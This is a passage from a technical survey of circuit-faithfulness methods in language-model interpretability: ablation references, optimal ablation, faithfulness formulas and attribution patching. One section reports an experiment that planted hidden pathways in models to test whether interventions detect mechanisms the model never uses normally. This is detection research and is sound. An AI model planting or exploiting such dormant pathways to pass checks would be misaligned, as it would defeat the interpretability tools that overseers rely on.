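Combining coordinates from two points in a disc can produce a point outside it. The same can happen in almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes, where every combination of coordinate values is possible. Grant and colleagues also measured three common interventions on real models and found that all three moved activations off their natural distribution, though none was plain resampling of a whole component.

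Li and Janson claim more broadly that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron alone creates a state that no input would produce. If so, we can't use realism to separate good replacements from bad ones, because almost all replacements are unrealistic.

Mixing in activations from a close partner prompt should still create fewer contradictions than mixing in those from a random prompt. Redwood Research's algorithm uses one random input to supply all the supposedly unimportant inputs to a given node, and a fresh one for each other node. Drawing every value separately would be a stricter test, but the researchers want the combined inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable". They write that they aren't sure which of the usual correlations matter.

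An unnatural state isn't necessarily misleading. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if it differs from natural states only in directions that later layers ignore. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from natural activations distinguishes the two. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. Each planted unit activates only when a signal exceeds the highest value it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways never affect the model's normal answers on those prompts. The researchers then altered activations to change the model's choice of pronoun or verb form. They repeated each run with the pathways switched off to learn which successful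 changes had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to which successes were genuine. A score of 1 means that a measure always ranks a pathway-dependent success as more suspicious than a genuine one, and 0.5 is chance. Two standard distance measures scored no higher than 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the pathway-dependent successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

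A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

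In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The rate reached about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. These rates are mildly reassuring for activation patching, but they may not apply to circuit tests, which replace values on thousands of edges at once instead of changing the residual stream at one position.

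### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a different question, which is how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They turn it into four premises:

1. Performance means agreement with the full model. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the task's prompts. It is zero for the full model, so the ablated model's loss is also its "loss gap".
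2. Only the component's value changes. The rest of the model stays as it was, with no retraining.
3. The replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt.
4. The relevant replacement is the one with the smallest gap. If two replacements both remove all information about the prompt and one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the extra damage.

The first premise addresses one of Redwood's objections. A replacement can't lower the loss by correcting the model's mistakes, because any departure from the model's own predictions raises it.

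The last premise relies on the distinction between deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need, while spoofing inserts information that misleads them. The inserted value may make the model treat *x* like some other input *x′*, or it may conflict with the values of the remaining components and put the model in a state that did not occur in training.

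Li and Janson illustrate spoofing with a model that has only two possible inputs, *x* and *x′*, and relies entirely on component *A* to distinguish them. It gives the first answer a probability of 1 on *x* and the second answer a probability of 1 on *x′*. If we could delete the information *A* provides, a sensible model would give each answer 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert *A(x′)* while the model processes *x*, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even when the inserted value is realistic, as *A(x′)* is here.

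Optimal ablation looks for the constant that causes the least spoofing. Writing *M(x, a)* for the model's prediction on *x* when *A* is set to *a*, define

*g(a)* = the average over task prompts *x* of loss(*M(x, a)*, *M(x)*)

The optimal constant *a\** is the value of *a* that makes *g(a)* smallest. The proof that no other prompt-independent replacement can have a smaller gap is short:

1. By definition, *g(a\*)* ≤ *g(a)* for every value *a*.
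2. Any other prompt-independent method either always inserts the same value, as zero and mean ablation do, or draws its values at random.
3. Because the draw is independent of the prompt, the runs that receive a particular value *a* cover the task's prompts in their usual proportions. Their average loss is therefore *g(a)*.
4. The method's overall loss is the average of *g(a)* over all the values it draws. None of those numbers is below *g(a\*)*, so their average can't be either.

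The earlier ReLU example shows how the best constant can differ from the mean. The activation was 2 or 6 with equal probability, and the neuron output 0 or 2. If the loss is squared error, setting the activation to its mean, 4, always gives an output of 0, so the error is 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. A random draw gives the wrong output half the time, which also averages 2. Setting the activation to 5 gives an output of 1, which is off by 1 every time, so the average error is 1. If the later computation were linear, the mean would be the best constant under this loss. Li and Janson therefore present optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

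The proof doesn't cover paired resampling or running the model on many reference values and averaging the predictions. For paired resampling, it fails at step 3 because each value is used only with the prompts whose partners produce it. For averaging, suppose that in the two-input example every value of *A* makes the model give one answer or the other a probability of 1, and no value makes it give each a probability of 0.5. Every constant then gives an infinite loss, while averaging the two predictions gives a loss of 0.69. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component which always conveys exact information may have no neutral value, and that even the best constant spoofs when there is none.

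### Results on IOI and Greater-Than

*a\** has no formula, so Li and Janson approximated it by gradient descent, starting from the task mean. They measured the loss gap for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on IOI, using partner prompts with random distinct names for the paired method.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with paired resampling | Average gap |
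|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Task mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Independent resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Paired resampling | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation is a third of the gap under task-mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, since both constants remove the same information about the prompt. They count optimal ablation's high correlation with paired resampling in its favour, because resampling from a close partner was the best existing way to avoid contradictory information.

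The two methods agree much better on the order of components than on the size of their effects. The median of 88.9% is close to equality, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under paired resampling because some components have a far larger gap when the partner supplies their value. Large gaps dominate an average, so these are probably components that a circuit study would care about most.

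The comparison also puts means and random draws at some disadvantage. Li and Janson averaged by token position without separating IOI's sentence templates, and their random draws could come from a different template, so both methods mixed up words with different roles. Independent resampling does much more damage on IOI than on Greater-Than, where all the prompts share a template, and Li and Janson attribute this difference to mismatched tokens. A separate mean for each template, as in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, might have done better, but it would depend slightly on the prompt, which breaks the third premise.

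Li and Janson searched for whole circuits separately with each kind of replacement, using a method that learns how likely each edge is to belong in the circuit. On IOI with 1,000 edges, the circuit for optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the one for paired resampling, 62% lower than the one for means and 88% lower than the one for independent resampling. On Greater-Than, where the partner prompt changes the starting year to end in 01, optimal ablation again had by far the lowest loss of the four, even though it used one constant per component for all token positions and the other methods could use a different value at each position.

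The 32% is the most striking of these figures because the constant did less damage than the partner prompt, even though a partner prompt, unlike a constant, can leave useful information in the ablated components. Li and Janson conclude that paired resampling must involve more spoofing. That would follow if both methods had ablated the same edges, but each method had its own circuit, so part of the difference may come from which circuits the search found.

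Paired resampling can also have a lower loss than optimal ablation. In a separate check on Greater-Than circuits with 200 to 300 edges, the loss was 0.021 for paired resampling and 0.029 for optimal ablation. Li and Janson had trained the constants for optimal ablation for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, so 0.029 is probably too high. But the proof doesn't rule out a lower loss for paired resampling even when the constants are fully trained.

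Li and Janson also compared the circuits from their search with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual one on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other methods, even circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual work should have found most of the important parts. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the manual circuits being good, which is one of the things a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

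Li and Janson also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject of each prompt with a fitted constant instead of random noise, then restored parts of the model to see which ones recovered the answer. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise only blurs the subject, so it probably left some of the information in place. The constant also concentrated the effect in fewer layers. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise, while most layers that seemed to matter slightly under noise had little effect under the constant. Nobody knows which layers are truly responsible, however, so the more concentrated results aren't necessarily more accurate.

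### What a fitted constant can hide

One objection to optimal ablation is that its constant can carry information about the task. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't indicate which prompt the model was given, but it can encode anything the prompts have in common. A clean-task mean over ABBA prompts alone has the same flaw, since it encodes where the repeated name first appeared, but optimal ablation selects for such values.

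The third premise therefore holds only relative to a set of prompts, which the researcher has to choose. This is a large concession to Miller and colleagues. Even the form of the constant helps define the task. In X-Proportion, a separate constant for each position could preserve the position signal, while a single constant for all positions would destroy it. Li and Janson used separate constants in their single-component tests and single constants in their circuit tests.

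Fitting so many constants might also amount to training the model to do the task. Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants around random circuits. The results show that constants alone can't make an arbitrary set of edges do the task. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit from their search. On Greater-Than, the figures were 0.90 and 0.03.

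This check doesn't rule out that the search chose edges and constants that work together in a way the full model never does. Using zero ablation, Drori's pruning found small circuits for a nonsense task, and adjustable constants would give a search more freedom. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

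Liu and Chen's results with planted pathways are a reason for some caution about that reply. They ran distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the direction in an activation that changes the answer, on models that already contained the pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathway was of a kind that pushes individual neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes got most of their margin from it. This shows that an optimiser will readily use a dormant mechanism if one exists. Optimal ablation may not fail in the same way, because fitting a constant is a different kind of optimisation and the pathways were artificial.

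*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that tests for the worst case instead of the best. It splits a model's weight matrices into subcomponents and estimates which of them matter at each token of a prompt. If a subcomponent doesn't matter, multiplying it by any number between 0 and 1 should leave the output unchanged. The method tries random multipliers and also uses gradient ascent to find those that change the output most, so an explanation can't pass just because one convenient set of multipliers works.

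Optimal ablation has the opposite weakness, so its large gaps are more informative than its small ones. A large gap means that no fixed value can adequately replace the component's output. A small gap is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the component, because it shows only that at least one fixed value works as a replacement.

Defining importance by the best performance without a component is also open to question. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no entirely precise definition of importance and that it may be impossible to prove one measure canonical. They reject one alternative, training models with dropout so that zero becomes a neutral value, because it would change the model under study. It would also encourage redundancy among many components, which makes a model harder to separate into parts.

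Paired resampling answers a narrower question. Li and Janson count its dependence on the prompt as a defect, since the partner may contain information that helps with the task. For someone studying how the model processes one detail, that dependence is the method's main strength, and a constant can't replace a good partner. But a constant needs no partner, which helps when prompts don't align. For example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" don't line up token by token, but a single constant can be used at any position in either sentence.

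### Optimal ablation in later work

Mueller and colleagues included a simplified version of optimal ablation in their benchmark. The full method learns the constants and the circuit together, which would have taken too much compute, so they fitted the constants first and then used them as reference values for edge attribution patching. They chose constants that minimise cross-entropy on the task's data, whereas the original method minimises the difference from the full model's predictions. The resulting circuits did about as well as those found with means and worse than those found with counterfactual inputs. However, the benchmark scored every circuit with counterfactual inputs, which favours circuits found the same way, so these results are weak evidence about whether optimal ablation measures importance well.

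*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation but uses counterfactual means for its robustness check. One direct test of Li and Janson's claim would be to find one circuit with optimal ablation and another with paired resampling, use each to predict which unusual prompts the intact model will get wrong, and compare their accuracy. The result wouldn't depend on any choice of replacement values. The bracket-counting circuit passed a test of this kind.

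## Faithfulness scores of published circuits under different references

Researchers usually report faithfulness as a percentage, using one of two formulas, and a change of reference affects the two differently.

### Two formulas

The simpler formula divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's:

ratio = *m(C)* / *m(M)*

The 87% for the IOI circuit is a score of this kind. The other is the rescaled formula introduced earlier, which also uses the empty circuit:

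normalised score = (*m(C)* − *m(∅)*) / (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

The reference affects the ratio only through *m(C)*, but it affects the normalised score through both *m(C)* and *m(∅)*, because *m(∅)* sets the zero point.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the circuit reaches 1.5 with either reference. The empty circuit's logit difference is 0 with means and −3 with rival partners.

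| | Mean | Rival partners |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | −3 |
| Ratio | 50% | 50% |
| Normalised score | 1.5 / 3 = 50% | 4.5 / 6 = 75% |

The circuit falls 1.5 short of the full model in both columns. The normalised score divides that shortfall by the distance between the full model and the empty circuit, as this rearrangement shows:

normalised score = 1 − (*m(M)* − *m(C)*) / (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

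That distance is 3 with means and 6 with rival partners, so the same shortfall lowers the faithfulness score by 50 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second.

The 75% isn't a mistake, though, because a circuit that still reaches 1.5 with rival partners has raised the metric from a lower baseline. If contributions simply added up, a circuit that supplied half of the effect would reach 1.5 with means but only 0 with rival partners. The ratio would drop from 50% to 0%, and the normalised score would stay at 50%. The ratio is stable across references if the reference doesn't affect the circuit's output, while the normalised score is stable if contributions add up. Neither condition holds exactly in a real transformer. A paper that reports *m(C)*, *m(M)* and *m(∅)* separately lets readers calculate both scores.

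For the same model, task and reference, both formulas rank circuits in the same order, because *m(M)* and *m(∅)* are constants and both scores increase linearly with *m(C)*. This holds as long as the full model's logit difference is positive and above the empty circuit's. The order can differ between formulas when the circuits are for different tasks. Suppose a circuit for another task has a logit difference of 2, compared with 3 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit. It scores 67% on both formulas, which is higher than the ratio of the right-hand circuit in the table but lower than its normalised score.

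### Where real empty circuits score

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) measured the accuracy of empty circuits in eight models. For IOI, the partner is neutral and changes only the second mention of the repeated name, as in MIB. The empty circuits chose the right name 49–56% of the time, which is about chance.

For subject-verb agreement, the partner prompt switches the subject between singular and plural, so its correct answer is the wrong one for the clean prompt. Empty circuits were right only 15–38% of the time on this task, again with two options. This is close to the models' ordinary error rates of 19–37%, because an empty circuit gets the clean prompt right only when the model gets the partner wrong. The zero point of a normalised score therefore depends partly on how often the model answers the partner prompts correctly.

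In one control experiment, Senthil Kumar swapped every head that fed the final output in each circuit for another head from the same layer. For agreement in GPT-2, the swap cut accuracy from 81.5% to 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The empty circuit scored 17%, so by the normalised formula the damaged circuit still had 43% of the intact circuit's advantage over the empty one. With 50% as the zero point, it would have had no advantage left.

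Normalised logit differences can also be low when accuracy is high. In a coarser version of the same experiments, a 13-edge IOI circuit for GPT-2 chose the right name on 96% of prompts but had a normalised score of 0.58. With a neutral partner, a circuit needs only a small positive logit difference to choose correctly. Across all 32 combinations of model and task, the normalised scores ranged from 0.53 to 1.25. Senthil Kumar suggests that scores above 1 occur because the partner's activations suppress parts of the model that work against the right answer.

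### Averaging across prompts

Neither formula specifies whether to average the logit differences before dividing or to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 1.8 / 2.05, or 88%. The separate percentages are 75% and 600%, which average to 338%.

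Wang and colleagues averaged across prompts before computing a percentage. Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the IOI circuit and got substantially higher scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

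The reference can make this problem better or worse for the normalised score. If a rival partner's logit difference is −4, the second prompt's denominator grows from 0.1 to 4.1, so its score can no longer become extremely large. If the partner is neutral, with a logit difference near 0, the denominator stays tiny.

### The IOI circuit re-tested

Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit while varying three parts of the procedure. They ablated either nodes or edges, and took the replacement values from either means over 100 ABC prompts or individual ABC prompts. They also either distinguished the token positions that the circuit specifies or treated all positions alike. They scored every version with the ratio.

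Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was significant for nodes (p = 0.00001, t-test) but not for edges. Both methods took their replacement activations from ABC prompts, so both kept the same shared information about the sentence, and the difference must come from using one prompt's activations instead of an average. A single draw is the same as a mean over one prompt, so this result fits the earlier finding that the circuit's score rises with the number of prompts in the mean.

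The choice may still affect edge scores. When two effects are similar, one can be significant and the other not, especially if the second measurement is noisier. To show that resampling affects nodes more than edges, researchers would have to compare the two gaps directly.

Ablating edges also consistently gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. This is surprising because edge ablation is usually stricter, since it also cuts any connection between two circuit heads that the circuit doesn't list. However, a logit difference has no upper limit, and some of the extra connections it cuts may have been reducing that difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and kept only the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this version matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, and a circuit that scores above 100%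 isn't reproducing the full model's behavior. Treating all token positions alike consistently lowered the scores.

These effects make it hard to compare scores between papers. If one paper ablates nodes with means and another ablates edges with resampling, the change to edges should raise the IOI circuit's score, while the change to resampling should lower it. The two effects could cancel out and leave the scores equal.

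Scores also varied widely between prompts under the same method. When nodes were ablated with means, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have a low spread, since otherwise very high scores may cancel very low ones in the average. They encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. A difference between references can still be real when it is much smaller than this spread, because researchers can compare the two references' scores on each prompt.

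### Docstring circuits

Miller and colleagues also re-tested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer, attention-only transformer. If a function takes the arguments "file", "run" and "client", in that order, and its documentation has described the first two, the model should write "client" next. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who published the circuit in 2023, tested it by resampling whole heads at all token positions, with replacements from prompts in the same format but with different argument names. They measured the share of prompts on which the right name got the highest score.

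Mean ablation of edges gave much better results than resample ablation. Miller and colleagues think Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had resampled edges instead of nodes, and more if they had ablated edges with means. So whether the edge test looks harsher than the original node test depends on the reference.

| Change to the test | IOI circuit | Docstring circuit |
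|---|---|---|
| Resampling instead of means | Lower, but significant only for nodes | Lower for edges |
| Edges instead of nodes | Higher | Lower with resampling |
| Specified token positions instead of all | Higher | Lower |

The last row has opposite results for the two circuits. Miller and colleagues take the low docstring scores as a sign that the circuit's heads are important at positions the published circuit leaves out.

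The columns also use different metrics, which may explain part of the contrast. A resampled activation can carry an argument name from the other prompt. If that name gets the highest score, the prompt counts as a complete failure, even if the correct name scored almost as high. In the Sports Players test, where every donor played a different sport, resampled activations similarly pushed the model toward wrong answers and reduced accuracy to zero.

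Mean ablation can also be the harsher choice, as Senthil Kumar found with different docstring circuits. Circuit condensation trains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. Each round cuts the remaining edges that a gradient estimate rates least important. It then trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, until the model's predictions through the remaining edges match the original model's. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task and predictions on other text stay within set limits. Throughout, the deleted edges carry activations from the partner prompt.

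With paired resampling, the final docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B had accuracies between 97% and 100%. Senthil Kumar then tested docstring circuits of other sizes with means:

| Model | Edges kept | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.92 |

Missing information alone cannot explain the zeros. The task offers four argument names, so a model guessing without the relevant information would be right about a quarter of the time. The means must have pushed these two models towards wrong names.

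Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive as the researcher ablates more edges. The three results fit that explanation. If the edge counts refer to the paper's main graphs, the two failing circuits kept about 1.8% and 2.5% of all edges, while the successful one kept 5.7%. Three circuits are too few to establish a trend, and the models differ in other ways.

Another possible cause is that the search and the training used only partner activations, so the remaining edges and the adapter may have come to rely on details that a mean removes. The training can't fully explain the sensitivity, because circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was cut. But those circuits also came from a search that used partner prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit scored better with means than with resampling, so neither reference always gives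 better scores.

This narrows the paper's claims without overturning them. When both used paired resampling, condensed circuits were smaller than the strongest published baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The zeros are consistent with that comparison, though they contradict a stronger claim that Senthil Kumar doesn't make, that these edges are enough to do the task whatever the rest of the model is doing.

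The paper also has a test whose target doesn't depend on any replacement values, although the circuits' own outputs still depended on partner activations. Senthil Kumar used each circuit's preference for the right answer to predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified model, and they did better in 10 of 11 comparisons. This is good evidence that the condensed circuits track the original model, but the test covers only subject-verb agreement and a copying task, so it doesn't support the docstring circuits.

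### A small advantage in copying circuits

Makou and colleagues studied copying circuits for rare and common tokens, and changed the reference to investigate a small effect. They had searched for circuits in five Pythia models under five conditions: four frequency bands and a mixed control. Some edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, forming a shared core, while others appeared in only one.

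They then added the edges found for only one band to the shared core and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If those edges were specialised for that band, they should help most there. The table gives the improvement in percentage points, first on the edges' own band and then on the others.

| Model | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
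| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

With resample ablation, the edges had an advantage of about two percentage points on their own band, which was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With mean ablation, the advantage wasn't significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093). With zero ablation, it was at most 1.2 points and was slightly negative in some models. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from the resampling procedure rather than specialised computation.

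The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the significance tests. In the three largest models, the advantage is bigger with means, between 4.8 and 6.9 points, but noisier measurements keep it from reaching significance. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the shared core almost stops working with means in those models, so the improvements start from an accuracy near zero.

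The zero-ablation results for the same three models have a different problem, because accuracy falls almost to chance and adding the edges barely improves it on any band. A two-point advantage can't appear when the total improvement is 0.1 points. Pythia-160M gives the best support for the authors' view, because with zeros the edges still add 12.7 points but their advantage disappears.

Makou and colleagues are more cautious about their second task, subject-verb agreement. With resampling, only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points. That advantage shrank to 0.2 points with zeros and roughly nothing with means. But when they compared the methods directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They point out that a significant result under one method and a non-significant result under another don't show that the methods differ. The same caution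 applies to the copying task.

Resampling could plausibly create such an advantage because the partner prompt replaces the repeated part of the sequence with random tokens from the same frequency band. A search on rare tokens therefore uses rare tokens in both the clean prompts and the replacements, and it may choose edges that happen to suit those replacements. Researchers could check this by testing a circuit on clean prompts from one band with partner tokens from another. If the advantage depends on the band of the partner tokens rather than that of the clean prompts, the reference is the cause.

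The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on settling this. Edges found for one band mostly help on every band. With resample ablation, the edges gave other bands between 81% and 97% of the benefit they gave their own band. With mean ablation, the range was 66% to 96%. The lowest figure comes from Pythia-1.4B, where the total benefit was small, so it is weak evidence that the largest model has more specialised circuits.

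### Necessity and specificity

The tests described so far keep the circuit and ablate everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running normally. It covers six tasks and five models, using two measures.

Necessity compares the circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

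The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. If the gap is near zero, the task's own circuit matters no more to that task than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

The researchers built circuits from whole components and from individual neurons. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. The table compares their zero-ablation results with their check using counterfactual means, averaged over all models and tasks:

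| Circuit | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The main findings hold whether ablation uses zeros or means. Ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating a random set, but component circuits are barely specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits are much more specific. Switching between zeros and means changes the average specificity gap by less than 7 points, whereas component and neuron circuits differ by at least 21 points with either search method.

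Results for individual models are less stable. For the RelP neuron circuits, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. The specificity gap of some component circuits changed sign, but these gaps were within a few points of zero under both methods, so the sign changes barely affect the conclusion.

These measures have an advantage over a plain faithfulness score because each is the difference between the results of two ablations that use the same kind of replacement. If zeros do extra damage whichever components they replace, much of that damage cancels. The circuits are also a small part of the model, so most activations keep their normal values. A faithfulness test on a sparse circuit replaces almost everything, so unusual replacement values can disrupt the result far more.

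The check doesn't cover paired resampling, which could change the numbers much more, as it did in Han and colleagues' neuron experiments.

### When a different score changes the conclusion

A change in the score can be harmless if the researcher only wants to know which of two circuits is better and their order stays the same. It matters more for the many search methods that return the smallest circuit reaching a chosen score. With the normalised formula and a cutoff of 70%, the circuit in the opening example would pass with rival partners and fail with means, although its logit difference is 1.5 both times. The search with means would then have to add edges until the score reached 70%, so the two papers would publish different circuits.

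The same circuit can look wrong under zero ablation and perfect under resample ablation. In a LessWrong post about circuit metrics, Niels and Iván describe a model that adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the whole task, and the other two nodes always output +1 and −1 on the task's prompts. If A outputs 5, so does the full model. A circuit that contains A and the +1 node outputs 6 if the researcher zeroes the remaining node. If the researcher instead resamples that node from another task prompt, it still outputs −1, so the circuit outputs 5, matching the full model.

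This disagreement is about what the circuit should include, as with the position signal in X-Proportion, so averaging over more prompts or running a better significance test wouldn't resolve it. But if a circuit passes with the mean over ABC prompts and fails with samples from those same prompts, the task hasn't changed, and the claim that the circuit performs it is not yet secure.

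## How the reference enters attribution scores

Many of the circuits tested above came from searches that never ablated most edges individually. Testing every edge exactly requires a separate run of the model on each prompt for each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of ablating all these edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass computes gradients, which give the rate at which the metric changes with each internal value.

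### Edge attribution patching

Suppose an edge carries the value *a* on the clean prompt, and let *m(r)* be the metric when it carries *r* instead. If *g* is the slope of the metric at the clean value, a straight-line approximation gives

*m(r)* ≈ *m(a)* + (*r* − *a*) × *g*

so the drop in the metric from ablating the edge is roughly

*m(a)* − *m(r)* ≈ (*a* − *r*) × *g*

Real activations are vectors, so EAP does this for each dimension and adds up the results. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, with clean prompt *x* and reference prompt *x′*:

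EAP(*u* → *v*) = (*a_u(x)* − *a_u(x′)*) · ∂*m*/∂(input of *v*), with the gradient taken at *x*

Some papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign. In either order, the gradient comes entirely from the clean prompt, and the reference only supplies a value for the subtraction.

The error in a straight-line estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance between *a* and *r*, so EAP should work better with a close partner prompt than with zeros or a distant mean. Syed and colleagues found that, even with partner prompts, EAP scores in the small docstring transformer explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered the published circuits better than Conmy and colleagues' search, which ablates edges one at a time.

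EAP fails if the metric is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. This divergence is at its minimum on the unablated clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero, whatever the reference.

### Averaging over several references

Take an edge with a clean value of 5 and a gradient of 0.4, and three reference prompts on which its value is 1, 2 and 6. The scores are

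(5 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.6

(5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2

(5 − 6) × 0.4 = −0.4

and their average is 0.8. The mean of the references is 3, and (5 − 3) × 0.4 is also 0.8. This always works, because *a* and *g* stay fixed while the references change:

average of (*a* − *r*) × *g* = (*a* − average of *r*) × *g*

EAP gives identical scores for mean ablation and for resampling averaged over the same references, because it approximates the effect of each ablation as linear. The order of averaging can matter for actual ablations, though, as in the ReLU example.

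The equality holds only for signed scores. Syed and colleagues describe taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts and then averaging. In the example, this gives (1.6 + 1.2 + 0.4) / 3, or about 1.07, while the mean reference still gives 0.8. If the references were 4 and 6, the signed scores would cancel to 0, but the absolute scores would average 0.4. Taking absolute values first therefore favours edges whose values vary widely across the references. This is useful because it keeps an edge that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* averages the signed scores first and then ranks edges by absolute size, so such an edge can drop out. Taking the median also breaks the equality, since the median of the three original scores is 1.2.

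The metric also has to stay the same when the reference changes, and in many studies it doesn't. Mueller and colleagues take the logit difference between the correct answers to the clean prompt and its partner. If the clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of" and the partner names Brasilia, the metric compares Albania with Brazil. If the partner named Paris instead, the metric would compare Albania with France, so changing the reference would change the gradient as well as the subtracted value.

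### When the mean comes from the scored prompts

A clean-task mean often averages over the same prompts that the search scores. If the edge has value *aᵢ* and gradient *gᵢ* on prompt *i*, and *ā* and *ḡ* are their averages over *n* prompts, the average score is

(1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*) × *gᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*) × (*gᵢ* − *ḡ*)

The two sides are equal because the deviations *aᵢ* − *ā* add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from every gradient changes nothing. The right-hand side is the covariance of the activation and the gradient, which measures whether they rise and fall together. For vectors, it is the sum of the covariances over all dimensions.

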